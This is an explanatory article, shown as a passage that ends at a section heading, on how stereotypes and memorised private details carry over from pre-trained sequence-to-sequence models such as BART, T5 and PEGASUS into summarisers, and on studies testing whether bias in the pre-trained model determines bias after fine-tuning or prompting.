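# Bias and privacy leakage carried from pre-trained sequence-to-sequence models into summarisation and other applications

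## How a pre-trained text-to-text model becomes a summariser

A sequence-to-sequence model, also called an encoder-decoder or text-to-text model, is a neural network that takes in one text and writes another. It can turn a news article into a summary, or an English sentence into a German one. Well-known examples from 2019 are BART, from Facebook, and T5 and PEGASUS, from Google. Their developers trained each model once on a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Anyone who wants a summariser or a translator can then fine-tune the pre-trained model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task.

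This saves a lot of work, but the finished summariser also contains things its builder never chose. Web pages and news archives include stereotypes and people's names, addresses and messages. A model trained on them can learn a skewed association, such as one between a surname and a nationality, and can retain a passage closely enough to reproduce it. Whether either appears in the summaries depends on how the model works, what task it is pre-trained on, and which parts of it later training changes.

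### The encoder, the decoder and the gap-filling exercise

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The encoder passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention replaces each token's list with a weighted average over the whole sequence, so the numbers for "bank" differ depending on whether it appears beside "river" or "loan". The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's output and the tokens already written to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The adjustable numbers that determine these calculations are the model's weights, or parameters, and the largest PEGASUS model has 568 million of them.

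Training shifts the weights so that the right output becomes more probable. If *x* is the input and *y* the output the model ought to write, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In T5 the same objective serves pre-training and fine-tuning, and only the pairs of *x* and *y* differ. For fine-tuning, people have to supply the pairs. For pre-training, a program makes them by damaging ordinary text and setting the model to repair it.

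*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced T5, illustrates the corruption with a line from a thank-you note. Suppose a random draw removes "for", "inviting" and "last". The table shows how T5 would process the sentence, and how BART and PEGASUS would process the same material.

| Model | What the encoder reads | What the decoder has to write |
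|---|---|---|
| T5 | Thank you (gap A) me to your party (gap B) week. | (gap A) for inviting (gap B) last (end marker) |
| BART | Thank you (gap) me to your party (gap) week. | Thank you for inviting me to your party last week. |
| PEGASUS | The rest of the note, with this whole sentence missing | Thank you for inviting me to your party last week. |

T5 drops 15% of the tokens and is trained to generate only the missing text, while BART is trained to reconstruct the entire text. For their large model, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, masked 30% of the tokens in each document and shuffled the order of the sentences. The masked spans average three tokens and can be empty, so the model must also predict how many tokens are missing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, removed whole sentences, choosing those that share the most words with the rest of the document because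 they reasoned that these together resemble a summary. On four summarisation datasets, this worked better than removing random sentences or the opening ones.

Gap-filling training rewards the model for predicting whatever most often fills the gap. After "the nurse said that", the most common pronoun in the training text scores best, whether or not that text represents nurses fairly. If the gap hides somebody's telephone number, the surest way to score well is to have memorised it. The same training that teaches the model grammar therefore also produces bias and memorised text.

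The training text is vast and only roughly cleaned. BART was trained on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages. For T5, Raffel and colleagues built C4, about 750 gigabytes of English web text from April 2019. They removed pages containing any word on a list of obscenities, kept only lines ending in proper punctuation, and deleted repeats of any three-sentence passage. They had no rule for removing stereotypes or personal details. Some versions of PEGASUS were trained on C4, and others on 1.5 billion articles from news and news-like sites.

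Lewis and colleagues observe that if the damage removed the whole input, BART would be equivalent to a plain language model, which produces likely text without a source text. The decoder keeps some of this ability when it is given an article. Fluent summaries depend on it, and so do hallucinations, which are content in a summary that the source document does not support.

### From pre-trained model to working summariser

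To turn BART into a summariser, its developers fed undamaged news articles to the encoder and trained the decoder to produce the summaries journalists had written for them. When generating a summary, the decoder kept five candidate wordings at each step, a procedure called beam search. T5 is fine-tuned in the same way, with a short instruction such as "Summarize:" placed before the article (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*). Fine-tuning can work with little data. PEGASUS beat the previous best results on six datasets after fine-tuning on only 1,000 example summaries for each. With so few examples, most of what the summariser does must come from pre-training.

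Full fine-tuning, the usual method, can change every weight in the model and produces a new model as large as the original for each task. Engineers designed most of the alternatives to save storage and computing, without considering bias or privacy, but the methods matter here because they differ in how much of the pre-trained model they leave unchanged.

Adapters are small layers inserted between the existing ones. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) froze the original weights and trained the adapters and a few scaling values. Each adapter compresses a token's list of numbers into a much shorter one, expands it again and adds the result to the original list. The adapters change almost nothing at first, so training starts from the pre-trained model's behaviour. On BERT, an encoder-only model, adapters scored 80.0 on a set of language-understanding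 tasks, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, also freezes the original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, take a weight matrix $W_0$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer which used to compute $W_0x$ now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Training changes only *A* and *B*. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, the width of the large BART, two thin matrices that are 4 wide hold 2 × 1,024 × 4 = 8,192 trainable numbers, against 1,048,576 in the original. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the pre-trained one before training begins. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on encoder-only and decoder-only models and applied it only to the attention matrices. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, describes the method as placing a pair of thin matrices in every linear layer.

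Last-layer training adds no parameters to the model. In *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) applied it to BART and T5 by updating only the decoder's final layer. They also used prefix-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a set of artificial tokens that the model attends to alongside the real ones.

Prompting involves no training. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text. A T5 model trained only to fill gaps is poorly suited to this. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that such a model's training never included inputs without gap markers or required it to produce ordinary running text. One remedy it tested was further training on continuing natural text.

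Whether a summariser keeps inherited bias cannot be predicted just from whether training freezes the original weights or updates them all. Even with those weights frozen, a few small adapters can change the activations passing through every layer above them. Full fine-tuning may leave an association intact if nothing in the task data counters it. Inherited bias therefore has to be measured in the finished system.

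### News datasets, word overlap and copying

Much of the evidence on summarisation comes from two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. XSum has 227,000 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each with a one-sentence summary by a professional writer. CNN/DailyMail has 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, with the bullet points the publishers ran beside them. These bullet points mostly stay close to sentences in the article, while XSum's summaries reword the article heavily.

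An extractive summary copies passages from its source, and an abstractive one puts the content into new words. Most summaries from BART-type models fall somewhere between, and density measures where. To calculate it, a program squares the length in words of each fragment that the summary shares with the article, adds the squares and divides by the length of the summary. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced the measure, gives the example of a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words, which scores (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. The score is the average length of the copied fragment to which each word belongs, counting zero for words outside any fragment. A summary made up of one copied twenty-word sentence would score 20. Density matters for inherited bias because a summariser that copies long stretches generates fewer new words, which leaves fewer places for a learned association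 to appear.

ROUGE, the standard measure of summary quality, counts the overlap between a generated summary and one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, even if other words come between them. On CNN/DailyMail, using an article's first three sentences as the summary gives a ROUGE-1 of 40.42, not far below BART's 44.16, but on XSum the same method gives 16.30, compared with BART's 45.14.

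ROUGE hardly detects bias or privacy leakage, so they need separate measures. If the reference reads "Fish protect coral reefs in Fiji" and the model writes "Fish protect coral reefs in Samoa", five of the six words match and ROUGE-1 is 83. A summariser that gives people the wrong nationality could lose a point or two and still rank first.

### Bias before and after adaptation

Intrinsic bias is a biased association that researchers measure in the pre-trained model before anyone adapts it. Downstream bias, which many papers call extrinsic bias, is unequal or stereotyped behaviour in the output of the adapted system. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that intrinsic bias causes downstream bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this hypothesis on classification tasks in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. For summarisation, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues traced associations between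 names and nationalities from pre-training into the summaries in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*

Studies of this kind often report a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no consistent relation. A high coefficient between intrinsic and downstream bias across many models would be consistent with the transfer hypothesis but would not prove it, because a third factor could cause both.

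Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays people, as when a summary calls a French citizen Korean because of her surname or drops the women from a story. Allocative harm is the unequal distribution of something of value, such as a job, a loan or medical care. A summariser seldom allocates such things itself, so allocative harm usually requires a further step, such as a decision based on the summary. If a recruiter reads only machine summaries of applications, and these leave out more of some groups' qualifications than of others', the applicants whose qualifications were left out can lose interviews.

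### Where a fault can come from

A fault in a summary can originate in pre-training, in the task data used for fine-tuning, or in the input document. In one of the sample summaries published with BART, the model, fine-tuned on XSum, summarised a news item about fish and coral off Fiji and added that the study had appeared in the journal *Science*. Nothing in the source supports this, so the error did not come from the document. The model cannot have retained a report of this particular event either, because Lewis and colleagues chose articles published after they assembled the pre-training text. The remaining explanation is a learned tendency to attribute research to *Science*, but the example alone does not show whether it came from the news and web pages used in pre-training or from the BBC summaries in XSum.

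*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) offers a way to judge whether each word in a summary comes from pre-training or fine-tuning. It compares the finished summariser's prediction with those of the pre-trained model before fine-tuning and a fine-tuned summariser, neither of which sees the article. If only the pre-trained model makes the same prediction, the word probably comes from pre-training. If only the fine-tuned one does, the word more likely comes from the task data. On CNN/DailyMail, the pre-trained model was suspiciously confident about some words, and the study concludes that it had probably memorised certain articles together with their summaries. On XSum, the word pairs that the method traced to fine-tuning were far more common in XSum's training summaries than in CNN/DailyMail's. The method is well suited to tracing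 a stray word but less useful when a summary errs by leaving somebody out.

An omission in a summary may come from the article itself. If an article quotes nine men and one woman, a summary that mentions only men may be faithful to a lopsided source. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found it difficult, with naturally occurring articles, to separate bias in the summary from bias already in the document. The remedy depends on the cause. If the summariser inherited an association from the pre-trained model, that model needs work, or fine-tuning needs to counteract the association. If the fine-tuning examples are skewed, the summariser needs better examples. If the articles being summarised are lopsided, retraining the summariser could make it less faithful to them.

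Private information can likewise leak from either the pre-training text or the task data. Leakage occurs because models memorise particular pieces of their training text. In a weaker form, called membership inference, an outsider learns only whether a given document was in the training data. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, note that pre-training text is mostly public, while fine-tuning sets more often contain material never meant for publication, such as patients' records. Public text may still include private details posted by somebody other than the person concerned. Only three of the attack studies tabulated in the paper target encoder-decoder models, so much of what researchers know about leakage comes from other designs.

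### Where these models stand now

By the time Zhang, Lipton and colleagues described the field, decoder-only models had become the standard design for large language models. These models have no separate encoder and process the article and summary as one continuous text. Chat assistants built on them now do much of the summarising that people once fine-tuned BART or PEGASUS to do. The older models still have some uses, including outside summarisation. For example, the text-to-image system Imagen encodes its prompts with a frozen T5 encoder, which carries whatever T5 acquired in pre-training into image generation.

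In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a new encoder-decoder model, T5Gemma 2, whose encoder and decoder each have 270 million, 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) report in *T5Gemma 2* that the largest version roughly matches Gemma 3, its decoder-only counterpart, on reasoning after pre-training (an average of 60.8 against 62.4). It also does better on long inputs (57.1 against 50.7), which is useful for summarising long documents. Their benchmarks include no summarisation dataset and no test of bias or memorisation.

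T5Gemma 2 went through more than one stage of pre-training. Its developers copied the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, into both halves of the new model, whereas BART's developers started from random weights. They then trained it on about two trillion tokens of gap-filling, with gaps ranging from a few tokens to three quarters of the text. A biased association or memorised passage in T5Gemma 2 could therefore come from Gemma 3 or from the gap-filling, and testing only the finished model would not show which.

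## Does bias in the pre-trained model determine bias after adaptation?

If the bias transfer hypothesis is right, the company that releases a model could remove bias from it once for everyone who later fine-tunes it. If the task data matters more, a less biased pre-trained model would help little, and each team has to check its own fine-tuning examples for bias.

Steed and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The stronger version holds that a biased pre-trained model produces a correspondingly biased system. The weaker version holds only that the pre-trained model determines most of the downstream harm. Even this is a stronger claim than saying that pre-training contributes to the harm, and some of the disagreement between studies comes from conflating these three claims.

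### Changing the pre-trained model and testing the classifier

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, an encoder-only model with 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned for two tasks. The first was to pick a person's occupation from a list of 28, based on their online biography. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns deleted, so the classifier can pick up gender only from other words, such as "mother". The second task was to classify just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, where toxic means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of the conversation.

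For occupations, they measured downstream bias with true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual surgeons, say, whom the classifier recognises as surgeons. They calculated it separately for biographies that originally used "she" and "he" and divided one by the other:

$$\text{TPR}_{y,g} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\ G=g) \qquad\qquad \text{TPB}_y = \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}}$$

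Here *y* is the occupation, *g* the pronoun and $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's guess. If a classifier recognised 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, the ratio would be 0.75. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

To measure intrinsic bias they used a pronoun-ranking test. RoBERTa scores sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", and then the same sentences with the occupation hidden:

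$$\text{PRB}_y = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

The *p* terms are the probabilities with the occupation visible, and the π terms are those with it hidden. Dividing by π corrects for any tendency of the model to give "he" a higher probability than "she" regardless of occupation. If the word "nurse" doubled the probability of "she" and halved that of "he", the result would be log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. A result of zero means the occupation favours neither pronoun.

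For the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues measured downstream bias by how often the classifier flagged harmless comments as toxic when they mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They measured upstream bias by having RoBERTa fill the gap in sentences like "my gay sibling is ___" and using a separate classifier to score how negative its 20 most likely words were.

At the outset the hypothesis looked sound. Intrinsic and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 across the occupations and at 0.59 across the identity terms. To find out whether one caused the other, the researchers then altered the pre-trained model in several ways and fine-tuned it again each time. They added random noise to its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. They applied SentDebias, a method that estimates which directions $v_j$ in the embedding space carry gender and subtracts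 them from each embedding *h*:

$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_j \langle h, v_j\rangle\, v_j$$

The experiments raised γ from its normal setting of 1 to as high as 50. The most drastic experiment skipped pre-training and fine-tuned a RoBERTa with random weights.

Hardly any of these interventions changed the occupation classifier's bias. The randomly initialised model started with none of RoBERTa's associations, and its pronoun rankings were almost uncorrelated with the original ones (−0.08). After fine-tuning, however, its pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with that of the pre-trained model. It had learned nearly the same stereotypes from the biographies alone, although its accuracy was lower (80.4% against 86.3%). SentDebias reduced the pronoun-ranking scores, but the resulting classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from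 a she/her one.

The toxicity results were less consistent. Removing pre-training or adding noise modestly lowered the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew. The model without pre-training was also a poor classifier, with 67.4% accuracy compared with 94.3% for the pre-trained model, so its errors are not a very good guide to those of a working system.

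### What the regression attributes to the task data

If downstream bias barely depends on the pre-trained model, something else must explain the original correlations of 0.43 and 0.59. Steed and colleagues suspected that both sets of training text contain the same cultural pattern. The web pages that teach RoBERTa to link nurses with "she" resemble the web pages from which the biographies came. They checked this with a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes when the others are held fixed:

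$$\log \text{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\,\text{share}_y + f_s + c_m$$

The share is the proportion of an occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data that use "she". The term $f_s$ accounts for differences between the test sentences *s*, and $c_m$ accounts for differences between the altered versions *m* of the model.

Across the pre-trained versions, the estimate for $\beta_2$ was 0.633, so a rise of ten percentage points in an occupation's share of she/her biographies adds 0.063 to the logarithm of the true-positive ratio, making the ratio about 6.5% higher. The estimate for $\beta_1$ was −0.018. Lowering the pronoun-ranking score by 0.3, as debiasing did for nurses, goes with a change of only about 0.5%, in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts. In the unmodified model, the coefficient on intrinsic bias is 0.043 without the share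 and −0.068 with it, so the apparent transfer disappears once the share is included.

These figures only partly support the conclusion that the data explains the bias. In the unmodified model, the regression accounts for half of the variation in downstream bias. Its count of 140 observations also overstates the effective sample size, because each of the 28 occupations appears five times, once for each test sentence, with the same downstream figure.

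Intrinsic bias did matter for toxicity. A rise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) in the negativity score was associated with 3.7% more false alarms. A rise of ten percentage points in the toxic share of comments mentioning a term was associated with 6.3% more. In the unmodified model, the coefficients for these two measures were close, at 0.591 and 0.650. The weaker version of the hypothesis fails for occupations, where pre-training made almost no difference to the pattern, but the toxicity results indicate that pre-training is partly responsible for bias after adaptation.

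### Why rebalancing the task data failed

Balancing the fine-tuning data, the obvious remedy given the regression, barely changed the bias. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers for each pronoun. The bias patterns before and after balancing correlated at 0.94.

Part of the reason is that the pronoun count is only a proxy for what the classifier learns from. Balancing changes the proportion of women among the surgeons, but not the wording of the remaining biographies. If the biographies of male and female surgeons describe different specialities or achievements, the classifier can still learn that one kind of description is more typical of the job.

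The toxicity data shows another reason. The researchers removed the comments that mentioned identity terms, so that the classifier could not learn from them that "gay" signals abuse. This almost completely changed the pattern of bias in the model with random weights (the correlation between the old and new patterns was 0.09), but barely changed it in the pre-trained model (0.93). RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Since the fine-tuning data no longer contained the word, the model must have been relying on how people used it in the pre-training text.

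This is the clearest sign of transfer in the study, but there is equally clear evidence that the task data can produce the bias on its own. Even a small number of comments mentioning a term gave the randomly initialised model the same biases as the pre-trained one. Either source is enough to produce the bias in the toxicity task, so cleaning only one of them fails. Fine-tuning puts the bias back into a cleaned pre-trained model, and cleaning the task data doesn't remove the bias the pre-trained model already has.

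If that is right, treating both stages should work better than treating only one. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, found some support for this with BERT and ALBERT, two other encoder-only models. None of the three methods they used to debias the pre-trained models reliably narrowed the gap in true positive rates. Editing the biographies narrowed it, and the smallest gaps came from combining edited biographies with a model pre-trained on similarly edited text. Jin and colleagues also report that a debiasing stage before the final fine-tuning can reduce bias in later tasks.

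Tokpo and colleagues succeeded with the task data where Steed and colleagues had failed, probably because they changed the wording as well as the counts. In one version, they deleted a much longer list of gendered words, including first names. In another, they added a copy of every biography with the gendered words and names swapped but the occupation unchanged. The same career is then attached to both a man and a woman, so those words no longer help the classifier predict the occupation.

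### Whether the measures measure the same thing

Tokpo and colleagues also object to one of Steed and colleagues' experiments. The pronoun-ranking test measures how likely RoBERTa is to produce "she" or "he" beside an occupation. SentDebias changes the model's output but not its inner layers. In this test it neutralises the pronouns, while the occupation words may remain as gendered as before, so the score can fall without much changing inside the model. In ALBERT, a simple classifier could still predict an occupation's stereotyped gender from the debiased embeddings almost as accurately as before. Fine-tuning could presumably recover the same information.

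Two common measures gave conflicting results about which debiasing methods worked. On BERT, a test based on distances between embeddings showed that Context-debias had sharply reduced bias and that SentDebias had made it worse. The pronoun-ranking test showed the reverse. If a supposedly debiased model is still biased, then finding bias in a classifier built from it is not evidence against the transfer of bias from the pre-trained model.

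The same difficulty affects a larger group of studies that look only at correlations. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, worked with word2vec and fastText, older systems that give each word one fixed embedding whatever sentence it appears in. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which starts from how much closer a word *w* lies to one list of words than to another:

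$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With career words in list *A* and family words in list *B*, WEAT adds up the scores of a set of male words and subtracts the scores of a set of female words. A large result means the embeddings of male words are nearer to those of career words, and the embeddings of female words are nearer to those of family words.

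Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues increased the bias in some word embeddings and reduced it in others, then trained hundreds of systems on them. Some systems did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For coreference, embedding bias as measured by WEAT predicted downstream bias moderately well with word2vec but not with fastText. For hate speech, the two were mostly uncorrelated, with scattered positive and negative exceptions.

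The missing correlations could mean that intrinsic bias has little effect on applications, or that the word lists in WEAT have little to do with the words that a hate-speech detector misclassifies. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested the second explanation by drawing the WEAT lists from the downstream tests. The correlations for coreference became moderate to high, while those for hate speech stayed low or absent. Mismatched words therefore explain only some of the missing correlations. Even where the link was strong, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a coreference system whose accuracy score differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

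In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared six measures across 19 pre-trained models that take context into account, none of them an encoder-decoder. Few pairs of measures correlated. One intrinsic measure used pleasant and unpleasant words, but the downstream tests it was compared with measured toxicity. When they replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the measure's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender.

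That jump is often the best argument that the measures are at fault, but it is a single result. Against two tests of toxicity detection, the corrected measure still correlated at only 0.04 and 0.17. At least seven of the 19 models were unsuitable for generating text, so the 0.91 comes from twelve models at most. Cao and colleagues also correlated how unevenly each model treated the groups without checking whether the same groups were treated worst at both stages, and two models could be equally uneven while disfavouring different groups.

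Small choices within a single measure can matter as much. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested BERT with template sentences that researchers use because they seem to carry no meaning of their own, such as "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person". Scores from some of these templates correlated weakly or even negatively with each other. The researchers also compared intrinsic measures with bias in occupation prediction, but across only five models. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate one is weak evidence either way.

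Downstream measures are no more stable. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained a RoBERTa-based classifier on the biographies and measured its precision for each occupation (for nurses, the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses). On the original test set, the gap in precision between women and men rose with the proportion of women in an occupation (a correlation of 0.71). When they removed test examples until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation for the same classifier was −0.89.

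The dispute continues. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still describes intrinsic measures that disagree with each other and can shift while downstream behaviour stays the same. A missing correlation between intrinsic measures and downstream bias is therefore weak evidence against transfer. Steed and colleagues' experiment with random weights is stronger evidence because it compares downstream bias directly, without using an intrinsic measure. The objection to SentDebias does not apply to that result.

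### Using one measure before and after prompting

One way to resolve the dispute is to use the same measure of bias before and after adaptation. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) did this with four decoder-only models already trained to follow instructions: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They adapted the models only by prompting, so the weights stayed fixed.

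The test sentences came from WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was", for example, the model has to decide whose day it was. Half of the sentences have one grammatically possible answer and half are ambiguous. To measure intrinsic bias, the researchers let the model continue the text. To measure bias after adaptation, they turned the same sentence into a multiple-choice question, either by itself or after three worked examples. For each occupation they then calculated

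$$\text{O-SB}_y = P(\text{choose } y \mid \text{he}) - P(\text{choose } y \mid \text{she})$$

which is positive when the model picks the occupation more often for men. Averaging the absolute values over all 40 occupations gives an overall figure for each model, on which 0% means no bias.

In all four models, the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same from one stage to the other, with correlations of at least 0.94. When the smaller Llama was made to reason step by step before answering, the correlation stayed at 0.97 or above. With 20 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, many chosen to contradict the stereotypes, the correlation never fell below 0.90.

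These correlations measure the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Something like this happened in the larger Llama, whose overall bias fell from about 22% to 10% when it answered multiple-choice questions. In the smaller Llama, bias fell from 28% to 7% on the unambiguous sentences but stayed near 50% on the ambiguous ones. The question format helps when the model can find the answer in the grammar, but the model still relies on the stereotype when the grammar gives no answer.

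The researchers also report correlations for question answering about other characteristics, including at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. These are harder to interpret. For age there were only two groups, old and not old, each measured five times. Two well-separated clusters of points almost always produce a correlation near 1 or −1, so the figure shows little more than that the same group scored higher before and after adaptation. The researchers also left out characteristics whose correlations were not statistically significant.

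### Why high correlations are easier to get with prompting

*Bias after Prompting* presents its results as overturning the belief that bias does not transfer. Its set-up differs from fine-tuning in two ways that favour a high correlation. First, the weights stay the same and there is no task dataset, so nothing overwrites the model's associations or adds new stereotypes. Second, both measurements use the same sentences. A model that continues a sentence by linking "she" to the nurse will probably make the same link when asked about that sentence. In Mistral, the attention patterns hardly differed between the two versions, which suggests that the model was doing nearly the same calculation twice.

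Other experiments partly test each of these explanations. Orgad and Belinkov show that the correlation between internal and downstream bias can depend on measuring both on the same data. They took RoBERTa models trained on several versions of the biographies and measured how easily gender could be extracted from their internal representations. When they measured this on the biographies, it correlated strongly with the classifiers' downstream bias. When they measured it on WinoBias sentences, it explained only about 2.5% of the variation in downstream bias.

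Keeping the weights fixed seems to matter less than one might expect. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, which does change the weights, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two versions' intrinsic biases. Further training therefore does not necessarily disturb an inherited pattern, although this comparison, too, used the same sentences for both versions. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies that tied gendered descriptions to particular jobs, whereas instruction-tuning data probably contains much less information about who does which job.

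The two studies are therefore compatible. When people only prompt a model, its existing associations are the main source of bias apart from the prompt. When they fine-tune it on a large dataset with a strong pattern, that pattern can outweigh those associations. A chat assistant that summarises on request resembles the prompted models, and a BART model fine-tuned on news articles is closer to the biography classifier. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and their study has no equivalent of the model with random weights.

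### Debiasing prompts

Sivakumar and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt that might reduce pre-trained bias. Telling the smaller Llama model to avoid stereotypes lowered its overall bias only from 27.8% to 25.8%. Asking it to explain which stereotypes might be involved, or to reconsider its answer, raised the bias slightly, to between 28% and 30%.

Two approaches had a larger effect. One replaced the gendered terms with neutral placeholders, had the model reason about the sentence, and then restored the original terms. This cut the smaller Llama's bias to 5.7%. The other began each question with a false generalisation that reversed the stereotype, for example that all members of a typically female occupation are men. Bias fell to 18%, or to 9% when the generalisation used "most" instead of "all". Harmless filler statements of similar form had no such effect, so the reduction came from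 the content of the generalisation.

Neither approach worked on every model. The table gives Sivakumar and colleagues' correlations between intrinsic bias and bias after prompting.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype ("all") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

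The negative numbers mean that the model now tends to favour women for the jobs it used to give to men, and vice versa, so they are not a sign of fairness. With the "all" version, the smaller Llama's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype dropped from 98% to 80%, because it followed the false statement even where the grammar contradicted it. A summariser given such an instruction might misreport who did what in an article that matches a stereotype.

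### Question answering and translation with encoder-decoder models

None of these experiments used an encoder-decoder model. Outside summarisation, some of the evidence about such models comes from question answering. BBQ, a benchmark of questions about short passages, tests whether a system relies on stereotypes to answer. For example, a passage might mention a well-dressed and a casually dressed guest at a party, and the question might be which of them was rude. In some versions the passage contains the answer, and in others the only correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

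*BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering* tested UnifiedQA, which is T5 fine-tuned on a collection of question-answering datasets, and found that it often gave the stereotyped answer when the passage left the question open. This is downstream bias in an encoder-decoder model, but it does not show that the bias came from pre-training. UnifiedQA could have learned the stereotype from the web pages used to pre-train T5. It could also have learned from the question-answering datasets that every question has a definite answer, and then guessed.

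Separating the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning would take experiments like those on RoBERTa. The pronoun-ranking test suits T5 because it was pre-trained to fill gaps, and a researcher could compare its scores for "she" and "he" before fine-tuning with UnifiedQA's answers afterwards. Fine-tuning a T5 with random weights on the same question-answering data would show what a model learns from those datasets alone, provided it answered questions well enough to test.

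Translation makes gender bias easy to see because many languages mark gender where English does not. In Spanish, for example, "the doctor" becomes *el doctor* or *la doctora*. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point to earlier work that used this marking to reveal bias in translation systems. If the English sentence later refers to the doctor as "she" and the translation has *el doctor*, the translation is wrong. If the English never indicates the doctor's gender, the problem lies partly in the source text, and a masculine translation is a guess that could be correct.

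A translation model built on a multilingual version of BART or T5 could learn to favour masculine forms from pre-training or from the translated sentence pairs used to fine-tune it, since the human translators may have favoured those forms. Counting the model's mistakes shows only that it is biased after fine-tuning. To show that the bias came from pre-training, researchers would have to fine-tune different pre-trained models on the same sentence pairs and check whether differences in the mistakes matched differences between the pre-trained models. Ladhak and colleagues' work on names and nationalities in summarisation comes closer to this test.

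## From a person's name to a false nationality in the summary

An article introduces Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris. A BART model fine-tuned on XSum summarises it in one sentence: "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers." Ladhak and colleagues call this a name-nationality hallucination, in which the summary gives someone a false nationality suggested by their name.

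Nationality errors are easy to trace because the article gives the correct nationality, so a wrong summary can't be blamed on an unbalanced source. The example does not quite prove that the name caused the error, because the article also mentions the writer's interest in Confucian culture, which may have led the model to choose an East Asian nationality. To isolate the effect of the name, Ladhak and colleagues changed only the names in thousands of biographies.

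### Swapping names in Wikipedia biographies

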